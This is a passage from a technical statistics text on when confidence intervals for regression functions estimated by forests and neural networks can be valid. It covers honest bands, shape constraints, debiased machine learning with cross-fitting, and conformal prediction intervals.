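If the researcher knew that m was constant, the average of all outcomes would have a standard error of 0.001, giving an interval of ±0.002. Without that knowledge, a weighted average of nearby outcomes gives about ±0.016 for the whole class, by the formulas of Armstrong and Kolesár. Choosing the width of the interval from the data can hardly improve on this. Their *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) shows that in large samples, an interval that must stay valid for the whole class would be only about 4% shorter even if it were designed to be as short as possible when m is constant.

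An estimator avoids this problem because it does not have to report its own error. If it smooths the bump away, its error is 0.01 when the bump exists, which is the order of error unavoidable for any estimator of functions with slope 1, and only about 0.001 when there is no bump. An interval of ±0.002 around the same estimate would therefore contain the true value when there is no bump but miss it when the bump exists.

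A band must allow for bumps at every position. Genovese and Wasserman prove that its expected width is at least of order (log n/n)^(1/3) for every function in the class, even a constant one. This matches the order of Stone's uniform rate for β = 1. With no limit on the slope, the expected width exceeds 2σ at a million observations and grows with n, because the function could have a spike at any observation.

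With d inputs, the bump fills a volume of order h^d and is undetectable when n h^(d+2) is small. The width is then of order n^(−1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, this is 0.32 for ten inputs and a million observations.

### Stating a bound in advance

The most direct response to this problem is to state a bound M on the slope or curvature of m, as the widened intervals described earlier require. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend choosing M from knowledge of the subject and repeating the analysis for several values. With one input, choosing a larger M to be cautious widens the interval only moderately. The width grows like M^(1/3) for a bound on the slope and like M^(1/5) for a bound on the second derivative, so tripling M widens the interval by 44% or 25%, respectively.

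The assumed smoothness can still change conclusions. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study of Head Start, a US preschool programme, which had found that helping poor counties apply for funding greatly reduced child mortality. Unless one assumes that mortality is almost linear in the poverty rate, the uncertainty is much larger than the original study reported.

*Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) measures how much such intervals reduce the power to reject false values. If the estimator's bias may be as large as b in either direction, no valid test is guaranteed to reject a value within 2b of the truth more often than its error rate. Freeman calls this range the dead zone and recommends reporting it. In the example, b is about 0.005, so the dead zone extends about 0.01 to either side of the truth, which is also the height of the undetectable bump.

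### Excluding deceptive functions

Bull calls a function deceptive if it looks smooth in the data but is rougher in reality, like the constant with a small bump. Self-similarity is a condition that rules out such functions. In the version of Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, the largest bias of an estimate with smoothing width w must satisfy

b₁ w^β ≤ largest bias ≤ b₂ w^β

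for all small w. The upper bound is just smoothness, while the lower bound is the new assumption. Together they let the researcher learn about bias that is too small to see. Comparing a coarse estimate with a finer one reveals the coarse estimate's bias, and the condition then limits the bias of the finer one.

The bump fails this test unless b₁ is tiny. In a histogram with bins of width 0.5, a slope of 1 can cause a bias of up to 0.25, but the bump of height 0.01 causes a bias of at most 0.01, which is 4% of that maximum.

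Bull proves that honest adaptive bands exist under a weaker form of self-similarity, and that relaxing his condition even slightly makes them impossible again. He also shows that a function drawn at random from a natural distribution over a smoothness class satisfies the condition with probability 1, for some value of the condition's constants.

But the researcher has to choose those constants. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that the band must be wider by a factor of order ε^(−1/(2β+1)), where ε is, up to a constant, the ratio of the lower bound to the upper one. For β = 1 this is about 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.01. The band is about as wide as if the researcher had known β and stated a slope bound 1/ε times the true one. The researcher cannot learn ε from the data either, so self-similarity replaces the need to know β with the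 need to know ε. Giné and Nickl do not advocate using their bands in practice without a thorough study of finite samples.

A second approach excludes only the functions that prevent adaptation at the given sample size. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) proves that an honest band can adapt between two smoothness levels only if the model leaves out rough functions that are too close to the smooth ones. The remaining rough functions must be at a distance of at least the order of the uniform rate for the rough class. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) proves the same for regression with fixed inputs. If the rough class has β = 1, this distance is about 0.024 at a million observations, ignoring constants. It shrinks as n grows, so the band is eventually valid for any fixed function, though not uniformly over the full class.

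### Covering a simpler function

Genovese and Wasserman instead weaken the requirement so that the band only has to contain either m or a simpler substitute, such as the best approximation to m that is constant within each of a few bins. The substitute replaces m only if the two are close on average but far apart somewhere. The researcher tests whether the simple model fits the data and, if the test does not reject it, centres a narrow band on that fit. They point out that many analysts already do something similar.

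The substitution can hide large deviations. With a million observations, 95% coverage and the threshold proved optimal, "close on average" means a root-mean-square difference of up to about 0.08σ. A deviation of σ at 6,500 observations meets this condition, so the band can miss it entirely and still count as correct.

Another weaker requirement is that the intervals cover m at 95% of the inputs on average. The undetectable bump takes up 2% of the inputs in the example, so intervals can miss m everywhere on the bump and still meet this requirement.

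### Monotone and convex functions

Low noted that monotone functions are an exception. If m never decreases, its average just to the left of x is at most m(x), and its average just to the right is at least m(x). The average outcomes on the two sides therefore bracket m(x) up to noise, whatever the slope of m. If m is constant and x = 0.5, the researcher can average over the whole left half and the whole right half. Each average has a standard error of 0.0014, so the interval is about ±0.003 instead of ±0.016. Using the data to choose how far to average widens the interval somewhat.

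*Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) gives a confidence interval for the function's value at a point, with expected length within a constant factor of the best possible for every convex function. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-restricted Regression in Multidimensions* (Datta, Mukherjee and Sen, 2024) constructs bands for functions of several inputs that are either non-decreasing in every input or convex. In the paper's idealised regression model with continuous data, the bands have their stated coverage at every n, and their width is almost of order n^(−1/2) where a monotone function is flat or a convex function is linear.

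These bands are guaranteed to be valid only if the assumed shape is correct. A higher dose may help patients up to a point and then harm them, in which case a band that assumes a monotone effect has no coverage guarantee. Economic theory often implies that a cost or production function is monotone or convex, so a shape assumption there is easier to defend than a numerical bound on the slope.

### What this means for tuning by cross-validation

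Researchers usually choose the depth of a forest or the size of a network by cross-validation, which compares the average error of several versions on held-out data. As with the earlier histogram, the usual interval would be too narrow even if cross-validation found the most accurate version. Armstrong and Kolesár calculate the effect for a method that fits a weighted straight line to the observations near x, when the second derivative of m is bounded. At the smoothing width that minimises the worst-case root mean squared error, the bias can be half a standard error, and a nominal 95% interval then covers m(x) 92.1% of the time. Multiplying the standard error by 2.18 instead of 1.96 restores 95% coverage. If the width is 50% larger, coverage with 1.96 can fall to 71.9%.

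Cross-validation can choose a much larger width than that, because its choice depends on m as a whole and not on the worst case near x. Suppose m is zero except for a triangular bump of height 0.02, and the researcher chooses the number of equal bins in a histogram. Splitting the data into M bins lowers the average squared bias by at most about (M − 1) × 0.02⁴ and raises the variance by (M − 1)/n. Since 0.02⁴ = 0.00000016 is smaller than 1/n = 0.000001, a single bin is the most accurate choice. The interval is then the overall average ±0.002, which misses the top of the bump by about 0.02 in practically every sample.

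Part of this failure is avoidable. A test aimed at the right place would find a bump of height 0.02 about 75% of the time, but a tuning rule based on average error is not designed to detect it. For bumps of height 0.01 or less, no tuning rule can help. Genovese and Wasserman therefore conclude from Low's result that cross-validation cannot be used to choose smoothing widths for intervals that must be valid over a whole class of functions.

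Rules for choosing the smoothing width at a single point can also go wrong. A common one bases the width on the estimated curvature of m at x. Armstrong and Kolesár consider m(x) = x⁴ at x = 0, where the curvature is zero. The rule then gives an infinite width, which means fitting one straight line to all the data. Software prevents this with built-in limits on the width, which then largely determine the coverage.

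The tuning target also matters for forests that estimate quantiles, the values below which a given share of individual outcomes falls. In *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), the average coverage error was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 95 of 108 simulated settings when the forests were tuned for coverage, but in only 30 when they were tuned for squared prediction error. These simulations concern the spread of individual outcomes, not intervals for m(x).

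There is a safe way to combine cross-validation with a stated bound M on the slope. The researcher grows an honest forest and chooses its depth, like its splits, on the half of the data that it does not average. Given its weights w_i(x), the forest's bias is then at most

M Σ w_i(x) |X_i − x|,

which the researcher can calculate and add to the interval. A poor choice of depth makes the interval wide but not invalid. The splits may even follow the CART rule, as long as no single weight dominates. Neumeyer and colleagues' band for centred forests likewise holds for a stated smoothness class. An ordinary neural network has no such weights, so it offers no such calculation.

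### Hidden structure does not narrow the interval

If a forest learns that only one of ten inputs matters, its cells become narrow in that input and span the whole range of the other nine. With uniform inputs, the average distance from the centre of the cube to an observation in such a cell is about 0.86, so the bound on the bias at the centre is about 0.86M. The forest's real bias may be close to zero, but the researcher can rely on this only by assuming in advance that the other nine slopes are small.

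The same holds for networks. For the earlier sum of five functions of two inputs each, with smoothness 2, the root average error of a least-squares network is of order n^(−1/3), or 0.01 at a million observations. Adding one small bump that depends on all ten inputs breaks this structure, and the bump cannot be detected from the data if its height is below the order of n^(−1/7), or 0.14. So an interval that is valid for all functions of ten inputs with smoothness 2 must be about 14 times as wide as the network's root average error, ignoring constants, however accurate the network is.

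Datta and colleagues' bands do adapt to the number of relevant inputs, because a function that is monotone in every input cannot contain such a bump. Without a restriction like monotonicity, a researcher who wants the narrower interval has to assume the structure rather than rely on the network to find it.

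## What can be inferred from a small average error alone?

The impossibility results above concern the value of m at one input or at all of them. Many studies have less demanding goals. A health ministry that wants to know how much a drug helps on average across all patients needs only a small average error. An insurer that wants a range for the next claim can get a valid one even if the estimate of m is poor.

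### Correcting an average effect

As before, D is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others. Write m₁(x) and m₀(x) for the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with inputs x, and ξ(x) for the probability of treatment at x. The target is the average treatment effect,

θ = E[m₁(X) − m₀(X)].

The estimated difference between treated and untreated people is a causal effect only if treatment is as good as random among people with the same inputs. Otherwise it is an adjusted difference between the two groups.

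The obvious way to estimate θ is to fit m₁ and m₀ with a forest or a network and average m̂₁(X_i) − m̂₀(X_i). Suppose n = 10,000 and each fit has a root mean squared error of n^(−0.3), or 0.063. If m̂₁ is too low by about that much almost everywhere, and the errors in m̂₀ average out to about zero, the estimated effect is too low by about 0.06. The standard error of an average over 10,000 people is of order 0.01, so a confidence interval based on it misses θ.

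The remedy is debiased machine learning, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed into a general method. It uses the residuals to correct each person's estimated effect:

S_i = m̂₁(X_i) − m̂₀(X_i) + D_i (Y_i − m̂₁(X_i))/ξ̂(X_i) − (1 − D_i)(Y_i − m̂₀(X_i))/(1 − ξ̂(X_i)).

The estimate of θ is the average of these scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The residuals of treated people reveal how far off m̂₁ is, and dividing by ξ̂ makes the treated people represent everybody. If the fits come from separate data, the expected error of the treated part at x is

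m̂₁ + (ξ/ξ̂)(m₁ − m̂₁) − m₁ = (m̂₁ − m₁)(ξ̂ − ξ)/ξ̂.

An error in m̂₁ therefore matters only where ξ̂ is also wrong. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this expression over x is at most the product of the two root-mean-square errors, divided by the smallest value of ξ̂. If ξ̂ also has a root-mean-square error of 0.063, the product is 0.004, while the standard error is of order 0.01.

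The constants still matter at this sample size. If half the people are treated, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the effect is the same for everyone, the standard error is 0.02. The bias could reach 0.016 if the errors of m̂₁ and m̂₀ were perfectly aligned with those of ξ̂, and a nominal 95% interval would then cover θ about 87% of the time. Such alignment is unlikely, but the ratio of bias to standard error shrinks only like n^(−0.1).

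Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal around θ if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and the treatment probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If both fits are equally accurate, each root average error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at n = 10,000. One error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough. In a randomised experiment the researcher knows ξ, so its error and the product are zero, and m̂₁ and m̂₀ only have to be consistent.

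The result holds uniformly over all distributions that meet the conditions with the same constants. It also requires no undersmoothing, so the researcher can tune each fit by cross-validation.

### Why the scores need fresh data

If a network reproduces every outcome in the sample, all its residuals are zero. The correction then disappears and the biased estimate returns.

Even uniform convergence does not prevent this kind of problem. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example in which the treatment adds the same amount to everybody's outcome. At each observation, their estimate of the regression function is off by a small fraction of the difference between the observed outcome and the true regression function. If the fraction is n^(−0.4), or 1/40 at n = 10,000, the estimate converges uniformly almost as fast as a straight-line fit. But if the same data are used to estimate both the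 regression function and the treatment effect, the bias in the estimated effect grows like n^0.1 relative to its standard error.

Cross-fitting controls the overfitting term while using all the data. The researcher divides the sample into, for example, five parts, computes the scores in each part from fits to the other four, and averages all n scores. Given the other four parts, each part's overfitting term has mean zero and variance of the order of the average squared error divided by n, so it is negligible if the fits are consistent. Honest trees rely on the same separation.

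The result depends on how the data are randomly divided, so Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure and reporting the median. They did this with 100 repetitions to estimate how much eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, raises people's net financial assets. With the data divided into two parts, forests gave an estimate of $7,770 and a small neural network $7,764, with standard errors of about $1,400. The other methods they fitted separately gave estimates between $6,830 and $7,806.

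### Deep networks

The requirement on the average error is one that theorems for networks can meet. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, prove that the squared average error of a fully connected least-squares ReLU network is at most of order

n^(−β/(β+d)) log⁸ n.

This rate is slower than the minimax rate, but faster than n^(−1/2) if β exceeds d. The estimated average effect is then asymptotically normal, provided m₁, m₀ and ξ are all this smooth. With ten inputs, they need more than ten derivatives, compared with more than five at the minimax rate.

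The condition relaxes further if the researcher can assume a simpler structure. If all three functions are sums of functions of two inputs each, with smoothness 2, the rates for least-squares networks in earlier sections give a squared average error of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, which is fast enough for any number of inputs. Hidden structure could not shorten a valid interval for m(x), but here it makes the estimates accurate enough for the short interval to be valid.

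Farrell and colleagues bound the overfitting term directly rather than splitting the sample, because they think neural networks need too much data for splitting. The direct bound requires β > d even in a randomised experiment. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network.

Their application is an experiment by a US retailer, which sent a catalogue to a random two thirds of 292,657 customers and recorded their spending over three months. Across eight network architectures, the estimated effect of the catalogue was between $2.37 and $2.61 per customer, with 95% intervals of ±$0.32 to ±$0.35. The simple difference between the two groups' averages was $2.56, and the standard deviations they report imply an interval of ±$0.33. The network estimates were therefore close to this difference, which needs no assumptions about m, and only about as precise. The theory gives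 little assurance for this sample, because log⁸ n is about 630 million.

### Which forests are accurate enough

The theorem that justifies an honest forest's confidence interval at one point does not justify one for the overall average when forests also estimate ξ. Colangelo and Lee (2021), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*, point out that the theorem bounds the error by n^(−(1−κ)/2), so an average effect requires κ < 0.5. But in their example, with α = 0.05, the theorem requires κ above 0.9915. Even with a single input and the most favourable settings, κ must exceed 0.878.

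Other forests qualify in special cases:

- A Mondrian forest is accurate enough with one input if the functions have bounded slope, and with up to two if β = 2.
- The bound of Mazumder and Wang for a single CART tree suffices if every cell has a split that removes more than half of the variance. This holds for m(x) = x but not for a sum of two uniform inputs.
- Vu and Watson's rate for greedy forests suffices if their index r is above 1.

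In a randomised experiment with cross-fitting, consistency is enough, so the consistency theorems for CART forests apply whenever their conditions hold.

Papers differ on how many methods are known to converge fast enough. Chernozhukov and colleagues write that suitable rates exist for most common methods. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) is more cautious, noting that only coarse rates are available for many promising ones. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Smooth Functionals of Nonparametric M-Estimands* (2025) lists methods that can reach the required rates. The list includes boosted trees and neural networks but does not include random forests. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, the corrected estimate with forests was almost unbiased and close to normal, while the uncorrected one was badly biased. The function in that simulation was very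 smooth and depended on few inputs.

The question is hard to settle with test data. With noise of variance 1, a root average error of 0.063 raises the expected squared error on new cases from 1 to 1.004. An estimate of that squared error from 10,000 new cases has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the increase.

### Doing without cross-fitting

Researchers have recently looked for ways to avoid cross-fitting or make it more stable. Chen and Chiang (2026), in *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence*, argue that cross-fitting reduces precision because each fit uses less data. The loss is worse when observations depend on one another in several ways. For example, sales records for 50 firms in 40 markets give 2,000 observations, but the amount of independent information in them depends on the smaller number, 40.

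Their proof uses localisation, the technique of Farrell and colleagues. It bounds the overfitting term for all functions at once in a shrinking set that contains the fitted function with probability approaching 1. This requires a limit on the set's complexity. An alternative proof requires the fit to change little when one observation changes, but Chen and Chiang consider that condition hard to verify outside a few well-understood cases.

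*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) keeps the separation of data and proposes a method called cross-bagging. Two analysts with different random seeds get different divisions of the sample and different fits, and cross-bagging is designed to remove both sources of variation. Leaving out one observation at a time would remove only the variation from dividing the sample, and the standard proof of normality does not extend to that approach.

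### Between the average and a single point

The correction works for any smooth functional of m in the sense defined earlier, including averages over a subgroup. For a subgroup that makes up a share q of the population, the bound on the bias grows like 1/q, because the errors of both fits may be concentrated in the group. The standard error grows only like 1/√q. In the example with n = 10,000, ignoring constants:

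| Share of the population | Bound on bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

We can therefore infer less from a small average error as the group shrinks towards a single input. For a fixed group, the bias still becomes negligible as n grows, but for a group that shrinks with n, the estimate must be accurate within the group itself.

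A dose–response curve is an intermediate case. Colangelo and Lee estimate the average outcome if everyone received dose t, using people whose dose is within about h of t. The standard error is of order (nh)^(−1/2), the same as for a histogram with one input, regardless of how many other inputs there are. They conclude that honest forests can meet their conditions. But in their example h must be smaller than n^(−0.987), so with a million observations nh is at most about 1.2.

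The profit per customer under a decision rule is also an average. Using one of their network architectures, Farrell and colleagues estimated the retailer's profit per customer as $2.03 if nobody received a catalogue, $2.22 if everybody did, and $2.36 if only customers who had bought something in the previous calendar year did. The confidence intervals for these estimates are valid because the rules were fixed in advance. A researcher who uses the data to search for the best rule must evaluate it on a second sample, and the interval is then for the profit of the chosen rule, not of the best possible one.

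### Prediction intervals for a new outcome

Conformal prediction gives a range for the next outcome and requires no accuracy from m̂. The split version works as follows:

1. Fit m̂ to one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute residuals |Y_i − m̂(X_i)| on the other part, for example on 999 observations.
3. Take the 950th smallest of these residuals, r.
4. For a new case with inputs x, report m̂(x) ± r.

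The new case's residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, because all 1,000 cases come from the same distribution and none of them was used to fit m̂. The probability that it exceeds r is therefore at most 5%. This holds at any sample size and for any forest or network, however badly trained, though a poor fit makes the interval wider.

This interval is not a confidence interval for m(x). It has to allow for the noise in one new outcome, so with normal noise of standard deviation 1 it extends about 1.96 on each side of the prediction even if m̂ is perfect. It can also miss m(x). Suppose 96% of customers make no insurance claim and 4% claim $1,000. With the prediction m̂ = 0, the 950th smallest residual is usually zero, and the interval then contains only 0. It covers most new outcomes but excludes the average claim, which is $40.

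The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If the noise has standard deviation 1 for nine tenths of cases and 3 for the rest, an accurate m̂ gives r of about 2.5. The interval then covers 99% of outcomes in the large group but only 60% in the small one.

Without assumptions, no method can give intervals of useful width with 95% coverage at every x. *Metric Conformal Prediction via the Conditional Expected Local Radius* (Qiu, Yao and Yu, 2026) restates this result from earlier work. If the inputs are continuous, take a region around x so small that, with probability 99%, the sample contains no points from it. Suppose every outcome in that region were equal to some extreme value B. The sample would be the same 99% of the time, so an interval with 95% coverage at x must contain B in at least 94% of samples, even when outcomes near x are ordinary. Since B can be any value, the interval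 has to be enormous.

### Where uniform convergence returns

Qiu and colleagues therefore aim for coverage at x that approaches the stated level as n grows. Their outcomes can be any objects with a distance between them, such as points on a sphere or whole probability distributions. They score a candidate outcome by how far from it one must go, on average, to include a given share of the outcomes expected at x. They then replace the score by its rank among the scores expected at x, which makes scores at different inputs comparable.

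A forest estimates the distribution of outcomes at each x. The method evaluates the fitted quantities at inputs and outcomes that come from the data, so convergence at fixed inputs is not enough. Qiu and colleagues prove uniform convergence for forests whose trees meet Wager and Athey's conditions, with the largest error at most of order n^(−γ)√(log n). Here n^(−γ) is the slower of the two rates, ignoring logarithmic factors, at which the standard error and the bound on the bias shrink in Wager and Athey's theorem.

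For outcomes between 0 and 1, the error in m̂(x) is at most the largest error in the estimated distribution function at x. So the theorem also implies that such a forest converges uniformly to m, at the same rate, if the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with x. Unlike the theorem of Bladt and Lemvig, this theorem allows final cells with only a few observations.

The rate is extremely slow. With ten inputs, γ is again 0.0068 at best, and the bound rises with n until the sample reaches about 10^32. Simulation results look better than the bound. With one input and a nominal level of 90%, coverage was close to 90% over much of the input range but fell short at the left end and just beyond the point where the outcomes began to split into two groups.

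### Which guarantee each use needs

| Use | What the estimate must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Range for a new outcome, valid on average over inputs | nothing |
| Average effect in a randomised experiment, with cross-fitting | average error goes to zero |
| Average effect with unknown treatment probabilities | product of two root average errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) |
| Average over a fixed subgroup | the same, with errors measured within the group |
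| Range for a new outcome, approximately valid at each x | uniform convergence of the estimated distribution, in Qiu and colleagues' proof |
| Effect for people with inputs x | asymptotic normality at x, with bias negligible or bounded |
| Effects for all x at once | a confidence band |

The effect for one person belongs near the bottom of this table, where honest forests give intervals under strong conditions. But these intervals are for m₁(x) − m₀(x), the average effect among people with the same inputs. Conformal prediction cannot directly give a range for the person's own effect, because calibration requires a sample of individual effects, and nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment.
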